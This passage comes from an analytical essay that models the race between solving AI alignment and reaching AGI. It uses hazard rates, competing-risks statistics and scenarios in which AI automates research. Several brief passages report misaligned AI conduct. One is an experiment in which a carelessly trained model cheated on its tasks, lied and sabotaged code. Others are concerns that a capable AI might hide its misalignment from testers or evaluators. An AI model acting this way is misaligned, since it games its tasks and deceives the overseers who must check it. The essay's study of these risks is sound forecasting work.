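| 3,600 | About 1870. Engineers had safety valves and much of thermodynamics, with 75 to 88 percent of the work still to do | About 1945. V-2 rockets could hit London |
| 10,000 | The 1880s. Close to done | About 1950. American engineers had test-fired captured V-2s and were starting to improve on them |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later. Almost done, or finished | About 1954. An American missile flew 200 miles, and a Moon landing seemed decades away |

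According to the essay, alignment is less finished than steam-engine safety was at the same point but further along than rocketry was, so it probably needs more work than steam-engine safety did and less than rocketry did.

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The essay estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it in 55 years. It is hard because it requires a new idea, which more people and money might not produce. If alignment is like this, much of the work so far may have been wasted, and person-years are a poor measure of how much remains. The essay argues that alignment is probably different, since safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions and fixing their faults one by one. But it allows that one of those layers may require an idea nobody has had.

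The field is growing by about 20 percent a year, according to the essay. If its total effort keeps growing at that rate from 10,000 person-years, it will match the steam-engine effort in two to six years and the Apollo effort in 32. The Apollo estimate is probably too short, because the field would need about 640,000 full-time people by then.

The essay describes its guess that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done as a gut feeling based mainly on the last five years of research, not on this arithmetic. The 20 percent figure leaves out detailed, laborious work that AI might take over. The essay expresses much more confidence that the field is less than 40 percent done, and it predicts a long final stretch in which people basically know what to do but are still reducing the chance of failure.

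A reader objected that a person-year of research now achieves more than one did in the nineteenth century, because researchers have better tools and share results faster. This affects the comparison with steam engines but, according to the essay's reply, has less effect on the guess of 10 to 20 percent, which already reflects how productive recent research has been.

With 20 percent growth, the total amount of work would be about two and a half times as large in five years. Alignment would then be 25 percent done if it is 10 percent done now, or 50 percent done if it is 20 percent done now. With 50 percent growth, the rate recommended in the essay, those figures would be 40 and 80 percent. The hope in the essay is for at least five more years before AGI, but five would not be enough at either rate.

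We can extend the projection to the date when alignment is solved and compare that date with the three windows for AGI. If alignment takes exactly T years and the window is H years long, alignment comes first with probability 1 − T/H, or zero if T is greater than H.

| Done now | Yearly growth of the field | Years to finish | AGI within 3 years | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 48 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
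| 20% | 50% | 5.7 | 0% | 43% | 88% |
| 10% | 50% | 7.5 | 0% | 25% | 84% |
| 20% | 20% | 8.8 | 0% | 12% | 82% |
| 10% | 20% | 12.6 | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The same guess gave a wait of 100 to 225 years when we assumed that research would continue at its average pace since 2001. Here it gives 6 to 13 years, only because we assume that the pace grows. A percentage without a growth rate is therefore almost useless as a forecast. The zeros are also too confident, because they come from treating a gut feeling as a measurement, and the job might be larger or smaller than guessed.

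### Does progress on current models count?

Any percentage also assumes that today's work is part of the eventual solution. People who know the current models very well disagree about this.

Jan Leike thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable", while Evan Hubinger still calls it "a hard, unsolved problem". If people only have to align a roughly human-level AI researcher and can then trust it with the rest, much of the remaining work is similar to what researchers do now. But if the difficulty lies in systems much more capable than people, the good behaviour of today's models could mean that researchers have mostly finished the easy part.

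Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape the character of its model Claude often change Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is some evidence against Leike's optimism. If the effects of training don't carry over from one situation to another in the same model, there is less reason to expect them to carry over to a much more capable one. But this is a finding about present methods, and researchers who can detect the problem can also test fixes.

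Leike, Hubinger and Lindsey all work at Anthropic, so their views don't cover the full range of opinion. *How hard a problem is alignment* suggests that people who think alignment is close to impossible may choose not to work at an AI company, and that those who think it is easy may choose a company less focused on safety.

Kokotajlo is one of the more pessimistic people outside the companies. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published in connection with the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, he says that alignment will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. One of his reasons is that a capable, misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for every serious fault and correct it. Another is that developers may have to stop and start again several times on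 the way to superintelligence. He thinks people could probably solve the problem with enough time, but he doesn't expect them to have enough.

The evidence that makes AGI look close has also changed the alignment problem, for better and worse. Researchers once worried that nobody could write down human values precisely enough for a machine to follow. Language models learn a great deal about those values from ordinary text, and *How hard a problem is alignment* regards that part of the problem as largely gone. The remaining part is getting a model to care about those values. The same essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model carelessly, on the kind of tasks it uses to train its real products. The model became obsessed with cheating on its tasks and was willing to lie and sabotage code to keep doing it. Someone who counts the abilities of language models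 as evidence for early AGI should also count both of these findings when estimating how hard alignment is.

### Turning "percent done" into a hazard

If every stage of a project took a predictable time, a project that was 10 percent done would have no chance of finishing next year, rather than a 10 percent chance, and the hazard would stay at zero until the last stage was nearly complete. The hazard is above zero now only because we might be wrong about how much is left.

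So instead of converting the percentage directly, it is better to write down the chance that researchers will finish by each of a few dates. These chances should allow for mistakes about the percentage, for different growth rates, and for the possibility that a missing idea makes the percentage meaningless. They should be round numbers, since the evidence can't distinguish 30 percent from 33. The average yearly hazard between two dates is then

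−ln(chance unsolved at the end / chance unsolved at the start) / number of years

Suppose someone gives alignment a 5 percent chance of being solved within three years, 30 percent within ten and 60 percent within thirty. The hazard is −ln(0.95)/3, or 1.7 percent a year, for the first three years, −ln(0.70/0.95)/7, or 4.4 percent, for the next seven, and 2.8 percent for the twenty after that. It rises at first because a growing field is getting through the work, then falls because, if alignment is still unsolved after the field has grown for ten years, it probably needs an idea that more work hasn't produced.

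The next table compares this forecaster with a more hopeful one and a more doubtful one. All nine chances of a solution are invented, though the middle row fits the projections above and Kokotajlo's view that ten years of human research would probably not be enough. The hazard is constant between dates, and the last column is slightly too low because it leaves out the chance of a solution after thirty years.

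| Forecaster | Solved within 3 / 10 / 30 years | Alignment first, AGI within 3 years | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 48 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 10% / 50% / 80% | 5% | 24% | 63% |
| Middle | 5% / 30% / 60% | 3% | 13% | 45% |
| Doubtful | 1% / 8% / 20% | 0.5% | 3% | 14% |

The middle row is close to what Laplace's rule gave when we counted from 2001, but this is a coincidence, since that rule doesn't use what researchers have learned. If AGI comes within ten years, moving to the middle row changes the estimate a lot for people who started elsewhere. Someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would go from 1.5 to 13 percent, and someone who counted from 2022 would go from 50 to 13 percent.

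The date of AGI still matters more than the choice of row. In the middle row, moving from the near forecast to the distant one raises the chance that alignment is solved first from 3 to 45 percent. If AGI comes within three years, even the hopeful forecaster puts that chance at only 5 percent. Raising it to 50 percent, with a constant hazard, would require about an 80 percent chance of solving alignment within those three years. That is a hazard of 53 percent a year, about thirty times the middle forecaster's rate for the same period. It is hard to see how research could go that fast unless AI did much of it.

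## Allowing for causes that affect both dates

A reader of Apart Research's *Safety timelines* objected that its 59 percent estimate came from drawing the two dates independently, when the dates are very unlikely to be independent. AI might help people develop aligned AI, new ways of looking at AGI might lead to new approaches to alignment, and progress on alignment might bring AGI closer. Apart agreed, and the objection applies equally to any other estimate that combines two separate forecasts.

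A cause that speeds up alignment research and AGI development equally makes their completion dates move together, but it doesn't necessarily help either finish first. We therefore need to know how each cause changes the speed of one relative to the other.

### Which way each cause pushes

The table includes the reader's causes and several others. It leaves out AI that does research, which could speed up both projects and has to be modeled separately.

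| Cause | Alignment date | AGI date | Alignment's speed relative to AGI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discovery about how AI systems learn | Earlier | Earlier | Depends on which field can use it more |
| More money and computing power | Earlier | Earlier | Unchanged if both fields grow by the same percentage |
| An alignment method that makes AI more useful | Earlier | Earlier | Depends on the method |
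| Competition between companies or countries | Probably later | Earlier | Lower |
| Public alarm about AI | Earlier, if it pays for research | Later, if it leads to restrictions | Higher |
| War or a deep recession | Later | Later | Roughly unchanged |

The second row depends on percentage growth in spending, so it can hold even though most new money goes to AI development. If alignment gets 2 percent of all spending on AI and keeps that share, alignment spending doubles when total spending doubles.

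Competition probably reduces that share. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition gives companies a reason to put most of their people and AI systems to work on making AI more capable. Competition also leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use systems at any given level of ability before better ones replace them. Because these are arguments and not measurements, we can infer the likely direction of the effect from them but not its size.

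Public alarm could also have the opposite effect to the one shown in the table, because a government alarmed mainly about a rival's AI may decide to build its own faster.

The reader mentioned two more links, which matter less here. An AI takeover would make it harder for people to solve alignment, but if it happened after AGI arrived, it couldn't change whether alignment had been solved before AGI. How quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it also mostly affects what happens after AGI.

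### Speeding up both projects equally

Let h_S and h_A be the hazards for alignment and AGI when research goes at its normal pace. Some shared cause multiplies both by m(t) at time t, so if m is 2 this year, each project is running at twice its usual hazard. Let M(t) be the total of m up to time t, which measures how many years of normal-pace research have gone by. The chance that neither project has finished by then is e^(−(h_S + h_A)M(t)), and the chance that alignment comes first is

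P = ∫₀^∞ h_S · m(t) · e^(−(h_S + h_A)M(t)) dt

Since M grows at the rate m(t), we can replace m(t) dt with dM. As long as research never stops for good, M goes from zero to infinity, and

P = ∫₀^∞ h_S · e^(−(h_S + h_A)M) dM = h_S / (h_S + h_A)

The multiplier has dropped out, so we don't need to know how it will change over the years. P is the same for every path it could take, just as the winner of a filmed race is the same at any playback speed.

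Uncertainty about the overall pace of research makes the two dates correlated. Suppose the hazards are 3 percent a year for alignment and 10 percent for AGI, and that a change in the pace of research will either halve both or double both, with equal probability. The correlation between the dates is then about 0.2. Someone who learned that AGI had taken forty years would suspect that research was slow, and would expect alignment to take longer too. But alignment has a 23 percent chance of coming first at either pace, so its overall chance is also 23 percent.

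A shared speed-up does change the chance of each outcome by a given date. If both hazards double, the chance that AGI comes first within the next ten years rises from 56 to 71 percent, and the chance that alignment is solved first in that period rises from 17 to 21 percent.

Statisticians have a more general version of this result. *Characterizations of identically distributed independent random variables using order statistics* (Bapat and Kochar, 1993) states that, for independent risks, the time of the first failure is unrelated to its cause exactly when the hazards stay in proportion. *Independence of Time and Cause of Failure* (Kochar and Proschan, 1991) shows that this also holds for dates that depend on each other, provided one uses cause-specific hazards. For alignment, this is the chance per year that researchers solve it now, given that it is still unsolved and AGI has not yet arrived.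 If the two cause-specific hazards stay in proportion, alignment is as likely to win a race that ends early as one that ends late.

If the ratio between the two hazards changes over time, speeding both up can change the result. In an earlier example, AGI's hazard stayed at 10 percent while alignment's started at 3 percent and rose by one point a year, which gave alignment a 44 percent chance of being solved first. Doubling both hazards in every calendar year lowers this to 37 percent, because the first of the two tends to arrive sooner, when alignment's hazard has had less time to rise. But if alignment's hazard rises because researchers are learning, doubling the pace of research should also make it rise sooner. The chance then stays at 44 percent.

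Causes that affect the two projects unequally are simple to handle when the hazards are constant, because the odds that alignment comes first are then h_S to h_A. A cause that multiplies alignment's hazard by k_S and AGI's by k_A multiplies these odds by k_S/k_A. Competition that doubled AGI's hazard and left alignment's unchanged would change the odds from 3:10 to 3:20 and lower P from 23 to 13 percent. A boom that doubled AGI's hazard and tripled alignment's would raise P from 23 to 31 percent, even though AGI would come sooner.

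### Alignment work that speeds up AI development

The best-known case of alignment research speeding up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. Some alignment researchers worked on RLHF because they expected more ambitious methods to build on it. RLHF also made models more useful. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, and the note *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* points out that InstructGPT performed as well as a model with about 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT also used RLHF.

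People disagree about how much this sped up AGI. One researcher who led early RLHF work at OpenAI made a wild guess that their work there from 2017 to 2020 had sped up powerful AI by perhaps a few days. The researcher thought companies would have adopted RLHF before long anyway, and could have built a similar product by training on examples of good dialogue. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The researcher answered that people had been underestimating language models and would soon have realized this in any case, probably when GPT-4 came out.

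Both estimates depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to establish. The critic's figure seems too high for RLHF's own effect if other products would soon have drawn the same attention. But the researcher's estimate of a few days covers only one person's contribution, not the whole line of work.

Safety research has also sped up AI progress in less direct ways. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has confirmed that the safety team he started at OpenAI did the company's work on scaling up models. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously.

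Alignment research that speeds up AI can still raise alignment's chance of coming first. If alignment's hazard is 3 percent and AGI's is 10 percent, work that adds one percentage point to alignment's hazard raises it by a third. To cancel the benefit, the work would also have to raise AGI's hazard by a third, or 3.3 percentage points. If it added only one point to each, P would rise from 23 to 27 percent. Speeding up AGI modestly is therefore tolerable, although people who care about how soon AGI comes may still object to it.

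Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models a broker that arranges for AI companies to share data and computing power, charges them a fee, and spends the money on alignment research. Some fraction of that spending leaks, speeding up AI development instead. If the fraction is too large, each deal does more harm than good, and a larger fund adds to the harm. Kapelko concludes that finding research that doesn't speed up the race would, at the start, be harder than finding the money.

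### When correlation does change the answer

Many forecasters give a median date and a spread for each event, and don't think about hazards at all. If both dates follow normal distributions, the gap between them does too. Write μ_S and μ_A for the average dates of alignment and AGI, σ_S and σ_A for their standard deviations, and ρ for the correlation between them. The gap, AGI's date minus alignment's, has an average of μ_A − μ_S and a variance of σ_S² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Sσ_A. Alignment comes first when the gap is positive, so

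P = Φ((μ_A − μ_S) / √(σ_S² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Sσ_A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used the same relation in reverse in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from how often people judged one specimen to rank above another, and worked back to the distance between the two on a psychological scale.

Suppose, for example, that the alignment date is still Apart's 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years, and that the AGI date is 2032, with a standard deviation of eight years.

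| Correlation between the dates | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15.6 years | 37% |
| 0 | 12.8 years | 35% |
| 0.5 | 9.2 years | 29% |
| 0.8 | 6.0 years | 20% |

Positive correlation lowers the chance that the project with the later average date finishes first. Alignment is five years behind on average, so it can come first only if AGI is late or alignment research goes unusually well. With a high correlation, alignment is usually late when AGI is late, so the extra time helps little. If AGI's average date were 2042 instead, alignment would be ahead, and its chance of finishing first would rise from 65 percent with no correlation to 80 percent with a correlation of 0.8. If the average dates were equal, the chance would be 50 percent at any correlation below 1 in this example.

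This is consistent with the earlier result that a shared speed-up doesn't change P, because the table holds each date's total spread fixed. A higher correlation then means that more of this spread comes from shared causes and less from separate ones. At a correlation of 0.8, for instance, it is as if one unknown delay with a standard deviation of eight years affected both dates equally, and alignment had a separate uncertainty of six years. The shared delay can't change which date is earlier, so only the separate uncertainty can put alignment ahead.

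Anyone who combines published forecasts for AGI and alignment has to ask where the uncertainty in each comes from. If forecasters are unsure about AGI mainly because they don't know how fast research in general will go, much of the same uncertainty should apply to alignment. If they are unsure because they don't know whether present methods will ever reach AGI, the two dates could be less closely linked.

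Causes that affect both dates also matter for estimates based on elapsed-time priors. Under Laplace's rule, with alignment research dated from 2001, treating the two unknown hazards as independent gave alignment a 67 percent chance of coming first. Suppose instead that the hazards rise and fall together, so that alignment's is double its average whenever AGI's is. The individual forecasts stay the same, but the ratio of alignment's hazard to AGI's is now fixed at 70 to 25, so P is 70/95, or 74 percent. If the hazards move in opposite directions as strongly as possible, P is about 64 percent.

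Here, correlating the hazards raises the chance that alignment is solved before AGI arrives, because the youth of the alignment field already makes that order more likely. If the first-trial probabilities are 1/300 for AGI and 1/1000 for alignment, AGI is more likely to come first, and correlating the hazards lowers alignment's chance of coming first from 34 to 27 percent.

With the forecasts of 2026, the effect can be larger. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to follow the near forecast, within 3 years, or the distant one, within 48, and can't decide between the hopeful and doubtful views of alignment described earlier. If the two questions are unrelated, alignment has about a 21 percent chance of coming first. If research of every kind is either going well or going badly, so that the hopeful view of alignment goes with the near date for AGI and the doubtful view with the distant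 one, the chance is only about 10 percent. If the hopeful view goes with the distant date, because slower AI development leaves people more able to work on safety, the chance is 32 percent.

### One discovery that finishes both

Some discoveries might finish both projects at once, making the two dates the same. For example, a good enough theory of how minds acquire their goals might show people both how to build AGI and how to choose its goals.

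Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, studied machines with two parts that can fail separately or together, as when one jet engine explodes and destroys the one beside it. Three independent kinds of shock are possible, one fatal to the first part, one to the second, and one to both. For the race, let α be the hazard of a discovery that finishes only alignment, β the hazard of one that finishes only AGI, and δ the hazard of one that finishes both. *Marshall-Olkin Distributions*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the chance of a tie,

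δ / (α + β + δ)

which is also the correlation between the two dates. Alignment comes strictly first with probability α/(α + β + δ).

The next table keeps alignment's total hazard at 3 percent a year and AGI's at 10 percent, and changes only how much of each comes from shared discoveries.

| Shared hazard | Alignment strictly first | Tie | AGI strictly first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0% | 77% |
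| 1 percentage point | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 percentage points | 0% | 30% | 70% |

Shared discoveries raise the chance that alignment is solved in time from 23 percent to as much as 30 percent if a tie counts as success, but can lower it to zero if a tie counts as failure.

Marshall and Olkin also allow for shocks that aren't always fatal. Suppose fundamental discoveries about intelligence come at a rate of 5 percent a year, and one in five of them would finish both projects. The shared hazard is then 1 percent a year. Discoveries that finish only one project add to that project's separate hazard.

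We can settle a tie between the two dates by asking what developers would know when they first had AGI. If one company makes the discovery and understands the alignment method before it runs the system, the tie should count as success. If rivals can build AGI from the discovery but need another year to learn how to make it safe, it should count as failure. This is better than breaking the tie at random, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, does by giving each tied score a random number. That works when the order doesn't matter much, but here the order is what we want to know.

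Forecasters often simulate the two dates by drawing pairs from a smooth joint distribution, which gives an exact tie a probability of zero, however high the correlation. *The Statistical Compass* uses Marshall and Olkin's model to warn about this. A forecaster who thinks one discovery could both solve alignment and complete AGI has to add that possibility separately.

### Why outcomes can't reveal the link

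The alignment forecast is for when researchers would solve alignment if AGI had not arrived. If AGI comes first, nobody will ever see that date, which makes it hard to learn from experience how strongly the two dates depend on each other. Medical statistics has long had a similar problem. *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) recounts how the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried in the eighteenth century to work out how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox, but nobody can tell how long a person who died of smallpox would otherwise have lived.

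More data would not solve this. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered experiments in which each animal faces several possible causes of death, and the only records are when it died and from what. He proved that even if the dates on which each cause would have killed the animal depend on each other, a model with independent dates can always fit such records perfectly. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence, though researchers who assumed independence had often taken it as reassurance.

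The error can be large. In one of his examples, animals that would escape one disease for longer tend to die of the other sooner. With the weaker of the two links he considered, if the first disease were the only danger, the true chance of escaping it for ten units of time would be 37 percent. The standard calculation, which assumes independence, gives 14 percent.

Suppose thousands of separate worlds ran the race between alignment and AGI, and after ten years alignment had come first in 17 percent of them, AGI had come first in 56 percent, and neither had happened in 27 percent. The chance that researchers would have solved alignment within ten years if AGI had not interrupted them is at least 17 percent, since they did so in that many worlds. It is at most 73 percent, the figure if they would otherwise have succeeded in time in every world where AGI came first. Birnbaum gives bounds of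 this kind, which come from work by Arthur Peterson. Assuming independence gives 26 percent, but the records provide no reason to prefer that figure to any other in the range.

Later statisticians found ways to learn more, but their methods need many cases. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which measured differences between cases can overturn Tsiatis's result. In the imaginary worlds, the difference might be how much each one spent on alignment. Dykstra and colleagues consider how to test whether the ratio of two hazards is constant or steadily changing. Our race will give us only one outcome. If alignment comes first, that won't show that a forecaster who said 10 percent was wrong about how the dates were linked, or even that 10 percent was a bad estimate.

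The formulas for independent races still work for dependent ones if we use cause-specific hazards, because the same theorem shows that an independent race can match the outcomes of any dependent race without ties. A forecaster can estimate these hazards directly by asking how likely researchers are to solve alignment in 2030 if neither event has happened by then, and asking the same about AGI. The answers should already account for any link between the two. Forecasting each date alone and then multiplying the probabilities as if the dates were independent can give the wrong answer.

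### A procedure for adjusting an estimate

Since outcomes can't tell us how the dates depend on each other, we have to reason from causes. Four steps seem enough for a rough estimate:

1. List the causes that could affect both dates, and leave out whatever the two forecasts already include. A forecast based on the current pace of AI already reflects the current level of competition, so only a change in competition should count.
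2. For each cause, estimate how much it would multiply alignment's hazard and how much it would multiply AGI's, then divide the first by the second. A cause that speeds up both equally gets a ratio of 1, and drops out.
3. Ask whether the remaining uncertainty about the two dates has a common source, and whether one discovery could finish both. If so, calculate P separately for each case, such as fast research and slow research, and average the results.
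4. Repeat the calculation with low and high values for the ratios, and report the range.

The middle forecaster from the earlier example gave an estimate of 13 percent if AGI comes within ten years. This forecaster might think that fiercer competition could multiply alignment's relative speed by 0.5 to 1, that public alarm could multiply it by 1 to 2, and that shared discoveries and general growth in computing power would leave it unchanged. Together, these causes could halve alignment's relative speed or double it.

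If AGI's dates stay fixed, halving alignment's hazard rate gives a 7 percent chance that alignment is solved first, and doubling it gives 24 percent. The forecaster should report 13 percent with a range of 7 to 24. The range will often be too wide for the middle estimate to mean much, and it would be wider if AI took over a large part of the research on either alignment or AGI.

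## Allowing for AI that does alignment research

Without help from AI, people are very unlikely to solve alignment within three years, so anyone who expects AGI that soon and still hopes alignment will be solved first is probably counting on AI to do much of the research. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* notes that using AI this way is central to the safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the same systems could also work on AI development, which would bring AGI closer.

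### A race in two stages

Suppose AI will be able to automate AI research in L years. Until then, people do the alignment research, with a constant hazard of h a year of solving alignment. The development work still needed for AGI at that point would take people D years without AI. AI multiplies the speed of this work by m_C and the speed of alignment research by m_S. A multiplier of ten means one year of research with AI achieves as much as ten years without it.

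The second stage then lasts D/m_C years. Alignment's hazard during it is h·m_S a year, so the stage adds h·m_S·D/m_C to the cumulative hazard. The first stage adds hL. The chance that alignment comes first is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−h(L + D·m_S/m_C))

The expression L + D·m_S/m_C is the amount of alignment research done before AGI, in years of work at human speed. The table uses illustrative values of 3 percent a year for the hazard, three years until automated research, and 15 years of development work after it.

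| Finish line | Speed of alignment research relative to development | Alignment research done in time, in human-speed years | Alignment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Half | 10.5 | 27% |
| AGI | Equal | 18 | 42% |
| AGI | Twice | 33 | 63% |
| Automated AI research | Does not matter | 3 | 9% |

AGI arrives in ten and a half years if both multipliers are 2, and in about three years and four months if both are 50. Alignment has a 42 percent chance of being solved first in either case, because equal multipliers cancel out, like the shared speed-ups considered earlier. With the earlier date but alignment research continuing at human speed, the chance would be only 9 percent. The low chances calculated earlier for AGI within three years rest on that same assumption about research speed.

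If the finish line is automated research itself, AI's help comes too late to count, and P really is about 9 percent.

The benefit of faster research therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the two multipliers and the amount of development work left before AGI. The start date of automated research matters much less. Starting in one year instead of three lowers the 42 percent only to 38 percent.

If the multipliers change over time, we can use their average ratio, as long as we average over development work rather than calendar time. Suppose development goes at five times human speed for the first ten years' worth of work and fifty times human speed for the last five. Alignment research goes half as fast as development in the first part and twice as fast in the second. That still adds up to 15 years' worth of research, so P is still 42 percent. However, two-thirds of the research would have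 to happen in the second part, which lasts only about five weeks.

### How much development work is left

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated something close to D. It first estimated how long people would take to get from one AI milestone to the next without AI's help and with a fixed supply of computing power, then separately estimated how much AI would speed this up.

| Stretch of development | Years at human speed (median) | 80 percent range | Speed-up at the start |
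|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15 percent chance of no gap at all | 1.5 to 10 | 5 times |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 times |

AGI is not one of their milestones, but 15 years of work starting from either of the first two would end before reaching a superintelligent AI researcher, which seems a reasonable place to put AGI.

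The three medians add up to 118 years of work, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to do in about one calendar year. If D is 118 and the multipliers are equal, alignment has a 97 percent chance of coming before superintelligence. That figure is much too optimistic to accept as it stands. If each stretch were at the low end of its range, D would be about 6 and the chance would be 24 percent. If D is 118 but alignment research goes only a tenth as fast as development, the chance is 36 percent.

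Even for AGI, fixing D at 15 years is slightly optimistic. If 15 is only an average, and the true amount varies as much as a waiting time with a constant hazard, the chance falls from 42 percent to 37 percent. Averaging the waits for AGI gave too high a chance earlier for the same reason.

Forecasts of how long the final stretch will last in calendar time can't replace D, because a one-year stretch, which sounds hopeless for alignment, could contain five years' worth of human-speed research or a hundred. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group has since published a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in which AI first automates coding and then research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Some simulated runs go from full research automation to superintelligence in months, while others stall until more computing power is available. After adjusting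 for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it takes less than three.

### Waiting for experiments

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but an experiment that trains a model for a week still takes a week. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would make coding about a hundred times faster but AI research as a whole only about five times faster, which is roughly what would happen if a fifth of research time did not speed up at all. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main limit on faster capabilities progress. One said that experiments already had to wait for computing power.

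A limit of this kind makes alignment more likely to be solved in time if it mainly slows development. Suppose AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, but developers must also wait a total of two years for large training runs. The second stage then lasts three and a half years instead of one and a half. If alignment research continues at ten times human speed throughout, P rises from 42 to 68 percent. This gain disappears if alignment research has to wait for the same training runs.

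Some alignment research can avoid the wait by using smaller models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the gap between a small test model and the first AGI will probably be much wider.

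The limit on development could also be weak. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that research labour can replace computing power more easily in AI than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. Lifland likewise expects that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. If development can make this switch but alignment research can't, the ratio moves against alignment.

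### Checking at human speed

Developers can check whether a model has become more capable by running it on a benchmark. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would take over, so they have to measure something related, such as honesty, and judge how much they can infer from it about the real danger. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites this difficulty as a reason safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities, especially if AI systems try to hide bad behaviour.

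*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that human reviewers will struggle with these judgements because there is no clear standard for a right answer and people tend to make systematic errors. An AI trained on reviewers' approval learns to produce work that looks right to them, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they miss. Some errors may also be ones that no person would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

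Suppose people do a share c of alignment research, measured by the time it would take without AI. AI does the rest as fast as it does development, and development needs no human checking. Then

m_S/m_C = 1/(1 − c + c·m_C)

The next table keeps the other inputs the same and uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's three speed-ups for development.

| Share of alignment research left to people | Development 5 times faster | 25 times faster | 250 times faster |
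|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 2 percent | 40% | 33% | 15% |
| 10 percent | 34% | 20% | 10% |
| 50 percent | 21% | 12% | 9% |

If people have to do some of the alignment research, the overall speed no longer cancels out. At 250 times human speed, AI would finish 15 years of development work in about three weeks, while 2 percent of an equal amount of alignment research would take people nearly four months. The faster AI becomes, the more it matters whether people can keep up with even a small part of the work.

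In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests that people could read the research as AI produces it and step in when they find a problem, instead of approving each step before AI takes the next one. He also points out that some AI development is hard to evaluate, which would slow it down too, and that companies will work hard to solve evaluation problems that hold back profitable automation.

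Some kinds of alignment research also need more checking than others. Carlsmith thinks that much of it is like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about conceptual work that no experiment can test before people have to rely on it, such as deciding whether many separate findings add up to a good case that a system is safe. A safety researcher's account, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, similarly argues that how far AI can automate research depends mostly on how conceptual the research is. A field could therefore automate nearly all of its experiments and still be unable to speed up some of its conceptual work.

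### When alignment research starts late

The model assumes that AI begins to speed up alignment research on the same day as it begins to speed up AI development. Carlsmith gives two practical reasons why the speedup in alignment research might start later. The field is young, so there are few examples of excellent work to train AI on and few experts to give feedback. And AI usually becomes good at a task only after somebody has put a lot of effort into it.

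Even a short delay before AI can do alignment research could lower P a lot. Suppose AI does development work ten times as fast as people from the start of the second stage, but can't do alignment research until a third of the development work is finished. In the six months that takes, alignment gets six months' worth of research instead of five years' worth, and P falls from 42 to 33 percent.

Alignment researchers might also need stronger models to study. If the most important problems appear only in systems close to AGI, the hazard could stay near zero until those systems exist, no matter how fast the research goes. Suppose researchers have no chance of success until five human-speed years of development work remain. With equal multipliers and a hazard of 3 percent per human-speed year after that, P is 14 percent. If having the right models to study triples the hazard, P is 36 percent.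 But at 25 times human speed, those five years of work would take about ten weeks, which leaves people little time to check anything.

### Dividing the computing power

AI systems that do research need computing power to run, and so do their experiments. A company can therefore directly change the ratio of alignment to capabilities research by deciding how much computing power to give each. Extra computing power is likely to bring a less than proportional gain, since the most useful work gets done first.

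Suppose that research speed on each side grows with the square root of its computing power, and that the multipliers are equal when alignment gets 10 percent and development gets 90. If the company raises alignment's share to 20 percent, alignment research goes about 41 percent faster and development only about 6 percent slower. The ratio becomes 1.5, and P rises from 42 to 53 percent. Cutting alignment's share to 5 percent would lower P to 33 percent.

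Companies should find the larger share easier to accept because nearly all its benefit comes from faster alignment research and very little from delaying AGI. Even so, *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* doubts that companies will spend their resources this way. Carlsmith also considers a shortage of computing power, money or staff an extremely serious way to fail, and says he has no clever solution.

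### Does alignment need AGI's help?

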